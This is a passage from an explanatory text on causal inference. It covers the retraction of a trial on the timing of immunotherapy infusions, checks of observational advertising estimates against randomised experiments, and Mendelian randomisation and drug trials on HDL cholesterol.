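- The published protocol carried a date in January 2022 but cited articles from later in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Chinese original also differed from the translations that the journal had received.
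- Scans reveal whether a cancer has grown, and the plan was to scan patients every six weeks, so the curve of patients without progression should have dropped in steps. It was unusually smooth. The researchers replied that COVID-19 had disrupted the scans.
- No patient dropped out of follow-up in the first year, and none stopped treatment because of side effects.
- The hospital randomised almost all patients on the day of treatment, which the editors called uncommon.

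It is especially hard to believe that no patients stopped treatment because of side effects. In two large trials of similar drug combinations, more than 13 per cent did. The rate was only 4.5 per cent in a recent Chinese trial, but even at that rate, the chance that none of 210 patients would stop is 0.955²¹⁰, or about 1 in 16,000.

Kleeman and colleagues also noticed that the protocol required staff to withdraw patients who missed their assigned hours in the first rounds. Withdrawing patients after randomisation can undo the balance between the groups. For example, if very ill patients tend to miss late appointments, removing them makes the late group look healthier. Reportedly, no patient changed groups, which would be surprising in a busy clinic unless the researchers had excluded those who did.

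The editors wrote that they "no longer have confidence in the integrity of the results", and all the corresponding authors agreed to the retraction. The trial's senior author, Yongchang Zhang, said an internal review had found that parts of the work might not meet the standards of a leading journal, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the health magazine POZ.

A retraction removes a study from the evidence, but it doesn't show that the opposite conclusion is true. In *Retraction is not refutation*, Buchwald and Lowe argue that the idea still deserves investigation. Buchwald has a stake in the question as one of the researchers behind a new trial of infusion timing, but the point is correct. Someone who thought in January 2026 that a modest effect was possible has no reason to think it less likely because the LungTIME-C01 data are unreliable. Anyone who became convinced in February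 should return to their earlier view and then consider the newer studies.

Earlier conclusions that relied on the trial also need checking. AMJ's *Time-Of-Day Immunotherapy Linked To Longer Survival* describes a pooled analysis of 29 studies and 6,129 patients that includes one randomised lung cancer trial. If this is LungTIME-C01, someone should repeat the analysis without it. But removing it wouldn't correct the biases in the other studies, and pooling studies with the same bias makes a wrong estimate look more precise.

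### An antibody that stays for weeks

Many oncologists doubted from the start that the hour of infusion could matter so much, because these antibodies last a long time in the body. Pembrolizumab, one of the two in the trial, has a half-life of more than 20 days, which is the time the body takes to remove half of it. A patient who receives it at 10 am therefore still has about 99 per cent of the dose at 4 pm. Whether patients are treated in the morning or the afternoon, they have plenty of the drug in their blood for many mornings and afternoons before the next infusion.

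One reply is that the first few hours after the first infusion have a lasting effect. The drug binds tightly to the first immune cells it reaches and detaches slowly, so the cells in circulation at that time might influence the whole course of treatment. Daina Graybosch, a financial analyst who covers cancer drugs, suggested this to Fierce Pharma as a hypothesis. Kleeman and colleagues say that if the antibody alone is responsible for the survival difference, some mechanism like this must exist, and only the timing of the first dose would matter.

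If the hypothesis is right, the hour of the first infusion should predict survival, and the hours of later ones should add little. The larger studies that grouped patients by the timing of their early infusions found small associations or none. Most of the large hazard ratios came from studies that also counted later infusions. This pattern is closer to what immortal time bias would produce. There are exceptions, including a small melanoma study in which patients who had all of their first four infusions in the afternoon survived 5.5 months, compared with 24.9 months for the others.

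Chemotherapy is another possible explanation when patients receive both treatments at the same visit. Its drugs have half-lives of hours, so the time of day could affect them more directly. In the Manchester data, however, the association was clearer in patients who had checkpoint inhibitors without chemotherapy. For lung cancer, the hazard ratio was 1.45 (1.12 to 1.88) for a checkpoint inhibitor as the first treatment, and 1.20 (0.93 to 1.54) for the combination. This is weak evidence against the chemotherapy explanation, because the intervals overlap substantially and both figures come from the analysis most exposed to immortal time bias.

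Even a perfectly run trial with LungTIME-C01's design could not have separated these possibilities. Some patients in its late group started immunotherapy as late as 8:39 pm and then received chemotherapy, at an hour when a hospital may have fewer staff to deal with a bad reaction. Randomising the hour therefore also randomises any differences in care that come with it. The combined effect may be what matters to a hospital deciding when to treat patients, but it would not prove anything about the immune system. Kleeman and colleagues recommend trials that randomise the hours of immunotherapy and chemotherapy separately, and others that change only the hour of the first infusion.

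### Trials under way

The TIME trial will randomly assign 99 patients with advanced melanoma to receive two checkpoint inhibitors together between 8 and 11 am, 11 am and 2 pm, or 2 and 5 pm. The treatment includes no chemotherapy that could complicate the comparison. In October 2026, the Melanoma Research Alliance's *MRA Meet-Up Series Summary* presented the trial to patients as still exploring whether the time of infusion matters.

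A trial in Pittsburgh is enrolling patients with many types of advanced cancer. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of Circadian Rhythm on Immunotherapy* describes random assignment to early infusions, which should finish by about 11 am, or late ones, which start after noon. The National Cancer Institute lists the main outcome as the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, in people with lung cancer. A copy of the registry entry on the website Syfrah gives a target of 350 participants.

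ESMO Daily Reporter mentions two more lung cancer trials. LungTime-C02 compares morning and afternoon treatment before surgery and assesses whether any living cancer remains in the tissue surgeons remove, which can be known much sooner than survival. TIME-NSCLC compares morning infusions of pembrolizumab with random scheduling. If half of the randomly scheduled infusions also fall in the morning, the difference between the groups will be only about half as large as in a trial comparing mornings with afternoons.

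These trials can test the large effects in the early studies, but probably not the small one in the veterans' records. For two groups of equal size, the number of deaths needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a hazard ratio at the usual significance level is roughly

deaths = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln HR)²,

where HR is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 requires about 65 deaths, and a ratio of 1.15 about 1,600. The same formula works for cancer growth or death combined. In the TIME trial, the earliest and latest slots will have about 33 patients each, so even if the cancer grew in all of them, the comparison could reliably detect only a doubling. If 250 of the Pittsburgh patients reach the main outcome, that trial could detect a ratio of about 1.4.

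A null result from either trial therefore wouldn't rule out an effect of 10 or 15 per cent, which would matter to patients because changing an appointment is so easy. But clinics can't treat everyone before noon. At the Californian hospital, 70 per cent of patients had their infusions later, and giving one person a morning appointment often means refusing it to another. Hospitals with too few morning appointments could allocate them by lottery, at least among patients who can come at either time. If enough hospitals did this and recorded how long patients survived, they would eventually have the 1,600 deaths they need.

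## Online advertising: adjusted estimates checked against randomised experiments

Hospitals and courts have rarely randomised the hour of a treatment or the order of cases, so it is hard to say how far the adjusted estimates are from the truth. Advertising platforms run hundreds of randomised experiments. Researchers can use a campaign's records to estimate its effect by adjustment, as if there had been no experiment, and then compare that estimate with the experimental result.

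Seeing an online ad predicts buying the product, and would do so even if the ad persuaded nobody. People can see the ad only if they are online during the campaign, and people who are more active online on a given day do more of everything there, including searching, signing up for services and shopping. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, call this activity bias (ad ← online activity → purchase).

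A hypothetical shop has 1,000 customers and runs an ad that has no effect on purchases. On the day of the campaign, 500 customers are active online, and 2 per cent of them buy something. The other 500 are hardly online, and 0.2 per cent of them buy. The ad is seen by 300 of the active customers, and six of them buy, a rate of 2 per cent. The other 700 customers include 200 active ones, who make four purchases, and 500 inactive ones, who make one, so their rate is 0.7 per cent. Comparing the two rates, the ad seems to have almost tripled the purchase rate.

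Comparing each person with themselves on other days doesn't solve the problem, because online activity comes in bursts. Someone who saw the ad on Tuesday must have been online that day, but may have been offline on Monday.

### The Yahoo experiments

Lewis, Rao and Reiley demonstrated this in 2011 with experiments at Yahoo, where all three then worked. Their 2015 chapter describes those experiments again and adds a test with a large retailer. In each case they first estimated the ads' effect without the control group, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to, and then estimated it with the control group.

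| Outcome | Estimate without the control group | Randomised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Searches related to a brand, on the day of its ad | about twice the usual number | 5.1% more |
| Visits to Yahoo sites after a video promoting them | a large rise | a small rise, not distinguishable from zero |
| Purchases from the retailer | a fall, three times the size of the randomised estimate | a rise of nearly 5% |

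In the search experiment, people who saw an unrelated ad also searched for the brand far more that day. For the video, the researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed the control group a political ad. Visits to Yahoo jumped in both groups, because someone doing tasks on one website that day was more likely to visit others. A third experiment gave similar results for people opening accounts with an online broker.

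The retailer's result has the wrong sign because heavy Yahoo users, who were more likely to see the ads, tended to buy less from this retailer anyway. They had also bought less before the campaign. Comparing changes in purchases instead of levels gave roughly the experimental answer, because the difference between heavy and light users was fairly stable over time. The same comparison would not have worked for the searches, where the confounder was a burst of activity on the day itself.

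Lewis and colleagues also suggest negative controls for advertisers who can't run an experiment. They could check whether a film ad "raises" searches for car rental, or whether people who saw a Toyota ad on a newspaper's website were as likely to subscribe to Netflix that day as people who saw a Netflix ad there the next day. These checks can fail when an advertiser targets people who have already looked at the product, because those people differ from viewers of an unrelated ad in more than how active they are.

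### One campaign in numbers

Facebook's experiments take all the users an advertiser wants to reach and randomly assign each to a test group or a control group. An automatic auction decides which ad fills each slot. If the advertiser's ad wins a slot on a control user's page, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead, so control users see what they would have seen without the campaign. Test users can see the ad, but many don't, because they never log in, the ad loses its auctions or they don't scroll far enough.

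In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues used 15 such experiments from 2015 to check observational methods. Their earlier draft (2016) gives the clearest figures for one of the experiments, a retailer's two-week campaign with 25.5 million users. To protect the retailer, they multiplied all purchase rates by an undisclosed constant, which leaves the comparisons unchanged.

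| Group | Purchase rate |
|---|---|
| Test group, saw the ad (about 25% of the group) | 0.104% |
| Test group, did not see it (about 75%) | 0.020% |
| Whole control group | 0.030% |

We want to measure the lift, the percentage by which the ad raised purchases among people who saw it. To calculate it, we need to know how often these people would have bought without the ad.

An analyst with no control group might use the rate among users who didn't see the ad, 0.020 per cent, as the comparison, which gives a lift of 416 per cent. Matching each exposed user with unexposed users of the same age and sex raises the comparison rate to 0.032 per cent and lowers the lift to 221 per cent. (The published lifts come from unrounded rates.)

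The control group gives the right comparison rate after a little arithmetic. Nobody knows which control users would have seen the ad, but because of the random assignment, about 25 per cent of them would have. The other 75 per cent should buy at the same rate as the unexposed users in the test group, since the ad reached neither. In a million control users, those 750,000 people account for 150 of the 300 purchases. The remaining 250,000 made the other 150, a rate of 0.060 per cent, or 0.059 before rounding. The experimental lift is therefore

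(0.104 − 0.059) / 0.059 ≈ 77 per cent.

Without the ad, the people who saw it would have bought about three times as often as the people who didn't (0.059 per cent against 0.020 per cent). Matching on age and sex raised the comparison rate to 0.032 per cent, which closed less than a third of that gap but removed more than half of the error in the lift. Lift is very sensitive to a low comparison rate, so it can improve a lot while most of the difference between the groups remains.

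The 2018 version reanalysed this campaign and put the experimental lift at 73 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 103. It also tried five more elaborate methods, which drew on users' characteristics, their neighbourhoods, their activity on Facebook and a score that summarised thousands of behavioural variables. With all of this information, the five methods gave lifts of 37, 74, 95, 99 and 100 per cent. The 74 per cent estimate almost exactly matched the experimental result, but the retailer could not have known which estimate was accurate without the experiment.

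### Fifteen experiments, then 663

The estimates were worse for most of the other campaigns. In half of the 15 studies, the estimated lift in purchases was off by a factor of three with every method Gordon and colleagues used. The estimates were usually too high.

In one online shop's campaign, only 6.6 per cent of the test group saw the ad. They bought about 40 times as often as the rest, so exposure to the ad would have been extremely useful for predicting purchases. The true lift was 2.4 per cent, but the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306 per cent. The researchers suspect that showing the ad to so few people let the delivery system select those most likely to buy. In another campaign, also with a true lift of 2.4 per cent, most adjusted estimates were between −6 and −14 per cent, which made a slightly beneficial ad look harmful.

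The researchers had picked these 15 studies by hand and used fairly conventional methods. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) addressed both limitations. It used a random selection of 663 large American experiments that began between November 2019 and March 2020. Many measured more than one outcome, such as page views, additions to a shopping basket and purchases, which gave 1,673 comparisons.

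For each comparison, the researchers discarded the control group and estimated the lift from the test group alone, adjusting for more than 5,000 features. These included age, interests, recent activity and purchases, and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to do what the advertiser wanted. They used double machine learning, which uses the features to predict exposure and outcome separately, and a simpler method that compares users with similar predicted chances of seeing the ad. Both methods used neural networks to make their predictions.

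| | Early outcomes, such as page views | Middle outcomes, such as filling a basket | Late outcomes, such as purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lift in the experiments | 29% | 18% | 5% |
| Median lift, double machine learning | 83% | 58% | 24% |
| Median lift, simpler method | 173% | 176% | 64% |
| Median error of double machine learning, in percentage points | 115 | 103 | 57 |
| Comparisons in which it removed over 80% of the naive error | 20% | 42% | 31% |

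Double machine learning came closer to the experimental result than the naive comparison did in about four out of five cases, and made the estimate worse in the rest. Its estimate differed detectably from the experimental result in 75 per cent of comparisons. The other 25 per cent may still have been far from it, because a difference is hard to detect when the estimate is very imprecise.

The errors varied more than the medians in the table suggest. Among late outcomes with a true lift of around 4 per cent, the middle half of the estimates ran from −62 to +41 per cent. With errors this variable, an advertiser could not correct the estimates by dividing them by a fixed number such as three.

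To find out which kinds of campaign adjustment did better in, Gordon and colleagues then trained a random forest to predict the size of the error and computed permutation importance. For both methods, the most important feature was the share of the campaign aimed at new customers rather than people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Errors were smaller in campaigns for new customers. This helps in deciding which estimates to distrust, but it doesn't show that switching to new customers would make an advertiser's estimates more accurate. Firms that look for new customers may differ from others in many ways, including how often people buy from them without any advertising.

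The difficulty also arises outside advertising. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) compared observational estimates with the results of four randomised experiments on an online platform. The observational estimates were poor in all four cases and had the wrong sign in three.

### Why 5,000 features were not enough

Facebook recorded most of the features on the Sunday before a campaign began, but it decides whether to show an ad each time a user opens a page. That decision depends on what the user has done since Sunday, which rival advertisers are bidding at that time of day and how much of the advertiser's budget is left. During the campaign, the delivery system also starts showing the ad to more of the kinds of people who are buying. Two users who had the same recorded features on Sunday can therefore differ by Thursday in ways that affect both whether they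 see the ad and whether they buy. For instance, one may have gone on holiday while the other started looking for a new sofa.

Gordon and colleagues attribute this more to the data than to the models. To reconstruct the choice, an analyst would need the chances that the ad enters each auction, that it wins, and that the user then scrolls down to it. Facebook probably holds billions of auctions a day, each involving hundreds of pieces of data, and platforms don't usually keep all of this.

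The 2018 study estimated how much the recorded variables missed by simulating an unrecorded variable just strong enough to make the adjusted estimate match the experiment's. For some campaigns, that variable had to explain more than all the recorded variables together.

The other reason is that advertising explains very little of the variation in what people spend, so slight confounding is enough to swamp its effect. Lewis and colleagues give typical figures for a retailer. Customers spend $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75, and a profitable campaign adds $0.35. With equally many exposed and unexposed customers, the share of the variance in spending that the ad explains is

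R² = ¼ × (0.35 / 75)² ≈ 0.0000054.

Suppose that online activity produces an association between exposure and spending with an R² of 0.0001, which is still far too small to notice in a plot. By the same formula, the spurious difference would be 2 × 75 × √0.0001 = $1.50, more than four times the true effect. Even if an analyst adjusted away three-quarters of that difference, the remaining bias would be larger than the effect of the ad.

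Such small effects are hard to measure even in randomised experiments, where the problem is imprecision rather than bias. With two million customers split evenly, the expected effect is 3.3 times its standard error, large enough to detect reliably. With 200,000, it is about equal to its standard error, and the experiment would usually miss it. An observational study has the same noise plus confounding, so a very precise observational estimate of such an effect should raise suspicion.

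More data could also create a problem. If an analyst had all the information that the delivery system uses, and the system left nothing to chance, the analyst could predict exactly who would see the ad. There would then be no comparable users who hadn't seen it, just as there were no evening hours when the restaurant's street lamp was off. In practice, exposure still depends partly on chance. A user may stop scrolling just before the ad, or a car maker may outbid a yoghurt maker for the slot for reasons unrelated to whether the user buys yoghurt. Adjustment relies on this chance variation, so the ideal data would record all the reasons for exposure that also affect buying and omit the others.

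### Better logs and past experiments

*Close Enough?* discusses several possible improvements, the most direct of which is to record each auction. Tunuguntla (2021) did this by building a separate bidding system, and used the records to estimate what would have happened if the advertiser had bid nothing. The estimate matched the result of a randomised experiment. This is encouraging, but the system was designed for the purpose. On a platform like Facebook, several teams run different parts of ad delivery, and a change to any part could disrupt the method.

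Platforms could also make more use of the randomness already in their ad auctions. To spread an advertiser's budget over a campaign, they sometimes leave its ad out of an auction at random, so an analyst can compare auctions that included the ad with auctions that didn't. This comparison estimates the effect only for the users and moments where the budget rule made a difference, which may not be the effect the advertiser cares about.

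A cheaper approach is calibration. The platform runs randomised experiments on some campaigns, then trains a model to predict their lift from figures available for every campaign, such as how many buyers clicked on the ad shortly before buying. Gordon and colleagues report that such figures can predict the true lift, even though they are poor measures of it by themselves. Each campaign is one case and its experimental lift is the outcome, so the task is prediction and the clicks don't have to cause anything.

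The prediction can still fail for campaigns unlike those in the experiments. Advertisers who choose to experiment probably differ from those who don't, so the platform would do better to choose test campaigns at random. It would also have to keep testing, because once advertisers are judged by a prediction based on clicks, they have a reason to design ads that attract clicks from people who would have bought anyway.

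A wrong estimate of lift can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a campaign is worth its cost if the lift is at least 10 per cent. An advertiser who estimates 83 per cent when the truth is 29 will rightly keep running the campaign, but one who estimates 24 per cent when the truth is 5 will keep paying for ads that lose money.

### Switching an ad on and off

Counting clicks on a shop's search ad would exaggerate the ad's effect, because many of the people who click would otherwise have used the free link further down the page. The shop may be unable to randomise which searchers see the ad, but Lewis and colleagues describe switching such an ad off at random times of day and comparing how many visitors arrive from the search engine with and without it. Experiments that assign a treatment to blocks of time are often called switchback experiments.

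Suppose a shop gets 100 visits an hour from the search engine during the day and 300 in the evening without the ad, and the ad adds 20 at any hour. If the shop advertises only in the evening, it will count 320 visits an hour with the ad and 100 without. The time of day accounts for 200 of the 220 extra visits. If the shop instead tosses a coin every hour to decide whether to run the ad, the time of day no longer influences whether the ad is on. With equally many day and evening hours, the averages will come out near 220 with the ad and 200 without.

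With only a few dozen tosses, the ad could still be on in too many evening hours by chance. The shop can prevent this by pairing each hour with the same hour a week later and tossing a coin to decide which of the two gets the ad. Every hour of the week then occurs equally often with and without the ad. Turning the ad on in odd hours and off in even ones would be riskier, as with the alternating labels in the Parkinson's simulation. If a popular television programme always started in an odd hour, its effect on visits would look like the ad's.

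Effects that outlast a block cause more trouble. Suppose that 15 of the 20 extra visits come in the hour when the ad runs, and five come in the next hour, from people who saw it and came back. With a fresh toss each hour, those five visits fall equally often in hours with and without the ad, so they cancel out and the measured effect is 15. With four-hour blocks, this problem affects only the first hour of each block, and the measured effect is about 19. Leaving out the first hour of every block gives the full 20.

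But longer blocks mean fewer coin tosses. Four weeks contain 672 one-hour blocks but only 168 four-hour blocks. The number of blocks limits precision more than the number of visitors does, because a thunderstorm or a football match can affect everyone online at the same time. This design is therefore poorly suited to an ad that people remember for weeks, which would need very long blocks.

Varying advertising by region avoids frequent switching and allows more time for slow effects. Gordon and colleagues describe an eBay study that randomised the company's search ads across 210 media markets. According to Lewis and colleagues, the eBay researchers estimated that the company had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year. Someone who searches for "ebay shoes" is very likely to buy shoes on eBay whether or not an ad appears above the results.

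## HDL cholesterol: a strong predictor tested by genetics and drug trials

Medical researchers have used both randomised trials and natural experiments to find out whether HDL cholesterol protects people from heart disease. A trial of a drug against heart attacks takes years and thousands of patients, so researchers also look for natural experiments, in which something other than a researcher has assigned the variable of interest more or less by chance.

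HDL and LDL cholesterol are the cholesterol carried through the blood in particles called high-density and low-density lipoproteins. In *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012) measured how each is associated with heart attacks in cohorts with more than 25,000 people. An additional standard deviation of HDL cholesterol was associated with 38 per cent lower odds of a heart attack (odds ratio 0.62), and an additional standard deviation of LDL cholesterol with 54 per cent higher odds (odds ratio 1.54). The two are about equally strong predictors, since inverting the HDL odds ratio gives 1 / 0.62 ≈ 1.61, which is close to 1.54.

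The calculators that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk therefore include HDL cholesterol. The American PREVENT equations and the European SCORE2, for example, combine it with age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other cholesterol measurements.

HDL cholesterol is one of 13 features that *Machine learning-based coronary heart disease diagnosis model for type 2 diabetes patients* (2025) uses to identify which people with diabetes also have coronary heart disease. When the features are ranked by average SHAP value, HDL cholesterol comes tenth and apolipoprotein A-I, the main protein in HDL particles, comes fifth. These two features carry much of the same information, so their contribution is probably split between them, and tenth place may understate how much HDL contributes to the predictions.

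*Atherogenic index of plasma and cardiovascular high-risk status*, from 2026, uses an index that combines HDL cholesterol with triglycerides, another type of blood fat. The index ranks fourth of six features in a model that predicts whether people belong to a high-risk category, not whether they later have a heart attack. If that category is defined partly by cholesterol readings, the index's rank partly reflects the definition.

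### Why raising HDL looked promising

In the cohorts that Voight and colleagues analysed, each extra 15 mg/dL of HDL cholesterol was associated with an odds ratio of 0.70 for heart attack. If the association were causal, a drug that raised HDL cholesterol by that amount would prevent nearly a third of heart attacks. A causal effect was plausible because HDL particles can take up cholesterol from artery walls and carry it to the liver. It was also encouraging that drugs that lower LDL cholesterol had already reduced heart attacks in randomised trials.

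*Association between the LIPG polymorphisms and serum lipid levels* calls low HDL cholesterol a "well‐documented and modifiable risk factor". Both adjectives are accurate, but "modifiable" means only that HDL cholesterol can be changed, not that changing it prevents disease.

Low HDL cholesterol may instead be a sign of other problems. It is more common in people who smoke, are overweight or have diabetes, all of which raise the risk of heart disease. Triglyceride-rich particles in the blood are another likely confounder. A protein called CETP moves cholesterol out of HDL particles in exchange for triglycerides from the triglyceride-rich ones, so people with many of those tend to have less HDL cholesterol. If triglyceride-rich particles damage the arteries, HDL cholesterol will predict heart attacks even if it has no effect on them (HDL cholesterol ← triglyceride-rich particles → heart attacks).

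Adjusting for triglycerides may not remove this confounding. Triglycerides vary considerably from day to day and rise after meals, while HDL cholesterol is steadier. A single triglyceride reading is therefore an inaccurate measure of the confounder, like the faulty log of day and night in the invented bike city, so HDL cholesterol can still look protective after adjustment.

Deaths from causes other than heart disease provide a rough negative control. Ko and colleagues followed about 630,000 people in Ontario and reported in 2016 that those with low HDL cholesterol were also more likely to die of cancer and other causes unrelated to the heart. Nobody expected HDL to prevent all of these deaths, so the result suggests low HDL cholesterol is partly a sign of poor general health.

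### An experiment at conception

Most people have two copies of each gene and pass one on to each child at random. If a parent has one copy with a variant that raises HDL cholesterol and one without it, the child has an even chance of inheriting either, regardless of the family's diet or income. Mendelian randomisation compares people who have such a variant with people who don't. Heart disease later in life can't change which variant someone inherited, so the comparison also avoids mistaking an effect of the disease for a cause.

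The variant is an instrumental variable, like the phone's coin toss in the proposed Parkinson's experiment. The method requires three assumptions:

1. The variant changes HDL cholesterol.
2. The variant and heart disease have no common cause. This can fail if the variant is more frequent in a population that has more heart disease for other reasons, so researchers usually adjust for ancestry.
3. The variant affects heart disease only through HDL cholesterol. This fails if the gene also changes triglycerides, for example. Geneticists call such multiple effects pleiotropy.

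Researchers can check the first assumption directly. They can look for violations of the other two, but they can't rule out violations involving variables they haven't measured.

Suppose the variant raises HDL cholesterol by b standard deviations, and each standard deviation changes the log-odds of a heart attack by θ. If there is no other route, the variant changes the log-odds by b × θ. Dividing by b gives the ratio estimate:

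θ = effect of the variant on the log-odds of a heart attack ÷ effect of the variant on HDL cholesterol.

Voight and colleagues studied a variant of LIPG, the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6 per cent of people carry the variant, and their HDL cholesterol is about 5 mg/dL (0.29 standard deviations) higher. If the cohort association were causal, carriers' odds of a heart attack should be 13 per cent lower (0.62^0.29 ≈ 0.87). In 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, the odds ratio for carriers was 0.99 (95 per cent interval, 0.88 to 1.11).

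The ratio estimate is ln 0.99 / 0.29 ≈ −0.03, or an odds ratio of 0.97 for each standard deviation of HDL cholesterol. Converting the ends of the interval in the same way gives a range from about 0.64 to 1.43. The cohort figure of 0.62 is just outside this range, so the variant data rule out the full cohort association but would fit an effect half as large.

Voight and colleagues also combined 14 other HDL variants into a score, and did the same with 13 LDL variants to check that the method could detect a known cause.

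| One standard deviation more | Odds ratio in the cohorts | Odds ratio from the genetic score |
|---|---|---|
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26) |
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 (1.45 to 1.63) | 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69) |

The genetic estimate for LDL cholesterol is larger than the cohort association. A likely reason is that people carry their genetic variants from birth, while a cohort study measures cholesterol in adulthood. For HDL cholesterol, most of the association disappears in the genetic estimate.

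### Variants that raise HDL in different ways

Voight and colleagues tested 15 HDL-raising variants individually. Six were associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six also changed LDL cholesterol, triglycerides or both. The table shows five of the 15, with approximate changes per copy of the variant.

| Gene | HDL cholesterol | Other blood fats | Odds of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPL | +3 mg/dL | triglycerides −21 mg/dL | −12% (−16 to −7) |
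| CETP | +4 mg/dL | LDL cholesterol −1 mg/dL | −4% (−7 to 0) |
| LIPG | +5 mg/dL | no change detected | −6% (−18 to +9) |
| LIPC | +2 mg/dL | triglycerides +6 mg/dL | +4% (0 to +7) |
| HNF4A | +0.4 mg/dL | no change detected | +31% (+12 to +54) |

(The LIPG figure comes from only some of the studies behind the overall odds ratio of 0.99.)

If HDL cholesterol itself were protective, variants that raise it more should generally lower risk more, but the table doesn't show this pattern. The LPL variant raises HDL cholesterol less than the CETP variant but lowers risk more, and it also greatly reduces triglycerides.

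One way to deal with pleiotropy is to adjust for it. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* (Thomas, Wei and Tall, 2021) did this with 343 variants and genetic data from 122,733 people with coronary disease and 424,528 without. Each data point in the regression is a variant instead of a person. The outcome is the variant's effect on coronary disease, and the features are its effects on LDL cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and triglycerides. The adjusted odds ratio for HDL cholesterol was 0.86 per standard deviation (0.82 to 0.91), which suggests some protection after all.

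The estimate of 0.86 doesn't contradict the earlier genetic score, because it is well within that score's interval of 0.68 to 1.26. The larger data set could detect an effect that the earlier one would have missed. But on the log scale the effect is only about a third of the cohort association, and the estimate depends on having adjusted for every other route by which the variants could affect the outcome. Thomas and colleagues found that 47 per cent of the HDL variants also affected triglycerides, and only 36 per cent had no detectable effect on the other blood fats, body weight, diabetes or blood pressure. Six variants passed their strictest filter for affecting HDL cholesterol alone.

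The researchers also looked at individual genes. Allayee (2021) highlights in a commentary, *Genetic evidence for independent causal relationships between metabolic biomarkers and risk*, that LIPG variants, including the one from 2012, now appeared protective. Variants of two other genes, LCAT and LIPC, raised both HDL cholesterol and the risk of coronary disease.

The LIPG result may not isolate the effect of HDL either. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* finds that the same variant is associated with more triglyceride-rich particles, an association that an earlier analysis of about 25,000 people had not detected. If those particles are harmful, they could have hidden a benefit of higher HDL cholesterol in the 2012 data.

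The different results for different genes also reveal a problem with asking about "the effect of raising HDL cholesterol." There are many ways to raise someone's HDL cholesterol to 60 mg/dL, and they seem to have different effects on the heart, so the question has no single answer unless it specifies how HDL cholesterol is raised.

### Six drug trials

A drug trial is similar in structure to Mendelian randomisation. Researchers randomly assign people to take a drug that raises HDL cholesterol, then count heart attacks. The trial gives a reliable estimate of the drug's effect, but it measures the effect of HDL cholesterol only if the drug doesn't affect the heart in any other way.

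Most of the drugs in these trials block CETP, which keeps more cholesterol in HDL particles and usually also lowers LDL cholesterol. The others contain niacin, a form of vitamin B3. The last column compares cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, between the drug and placebo groups, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug. The exact list of events varied between trials.

| Trial and drug | Patients | HDL cholesterol | LDL cholesterol | Ratio of event rates |
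|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUMINATE (2007), torcetrapib | 15,067 | up 72% | down 25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| AIM-HIGH (2011), niacin | 3,414 | from 35 to 42 mg/dL | from 74 to 62 mg/dL | 1.02 (0.87 to 1.21) |
| dal-OUTCOMES (2012), dalcetrapib | 15,871 | up 31–40% (placebo 4–11%) | little change | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| HPS2-THRIVE (2014), niacin with laropiprant | 25,673 | 6 mg/dL higher than on placebo | 10 mg/dL lower than on placebo | 0.96 (0.90 to 1.03) |
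| ACCELERATE (2017), evacetrapib | 12,092 | up 133% | down 31% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| REVEAL (2017), anacetrapib | 30,449 | 43 mg/dL higher than on placebo | non-HDL cholesterol 17 mg/dL lower | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |

The death rate was 58 per cent higher in patients who took torcetrapib, and the researchers stopped the trial early. But the drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Supporters of the HDL hypothesis could reasonably argue that these side effects had outweighed a real benefit.

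That explanation works less well for dalcetrapib, which hardly affected blood pressure. The drug also left LDL cholesterol almost unchanged, so its trial comes closest to testing the effect of HDL cholesterol by itself. HDL cholesterol rose by about a third, but there was no sign of fewer cardiovascular events.

The niacin trials allow a rough calculation. In an interview by Campbell (2026), in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, the professor of public health Kausik Ray gives a rule of thumb for LDL cholesterol, that lowering it by 38 mg/dL reduces risk by 22 per cent. For HPS2-THRIVE, the expected ratios are

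from the fall in LDL cholesterol: 0.78^(10/38) ≈ 0.94

from the rise in HDL cholesterol, if the cohort association were causal: 0.70^(6/15) ≈ 0.87.

The observed ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.03. This fits the LDL prediction but not the HDL prediction, and it fits the two combined even less well. Niacin can also worsen diabetes, which could have hidden a small benefit.

Only anacetrapib reduced events. Over about four years, 10.8 per cent of patients on the drug had a major coronary event, compared with 11.8 per cent on placebo. The drug roughly doubled HDL cholesterol and lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is total cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol and so includes the cholesterol in every particle thought to clog arteries. Applying the same calculation to both changes gives

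from the fall in non-HDL cholesterol: 0.78^(17/38) ≈ 0.89

from the rise in HDL cholesterol: 0.70^(43/15) ≈ 0.36.

The observed ratio was 0.91. The fall in non-HDL cholesterol is therefore enough to explain the whole benefit. If the cohort association for HDL cholesterol were causal, the rise in HDL cholesterol should have prevented nearly two-thirds of events. That prediction is an extrapolation, because the association levels off at high HDL cholesterol, but no plausible correction would bring the predicted ratio near 0.91.

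Evacetrapib is harder to explain, because it lowered LDL cholesterol by 31 per cent without any benefit. Its trial lasted only about two years, and the benefit of lower LDL cholesterol takes time to build up. CETP inhibitors also make some standard LDL measurements unreliable, so the harmful particles may have decreased by less than 31 per cent. Both explanations are plausible, but researchers proposed them after seeing the result. Neither supports the HDL hypothesis, since evacetrapib more than doubled HDL cholesterol without any benefit.

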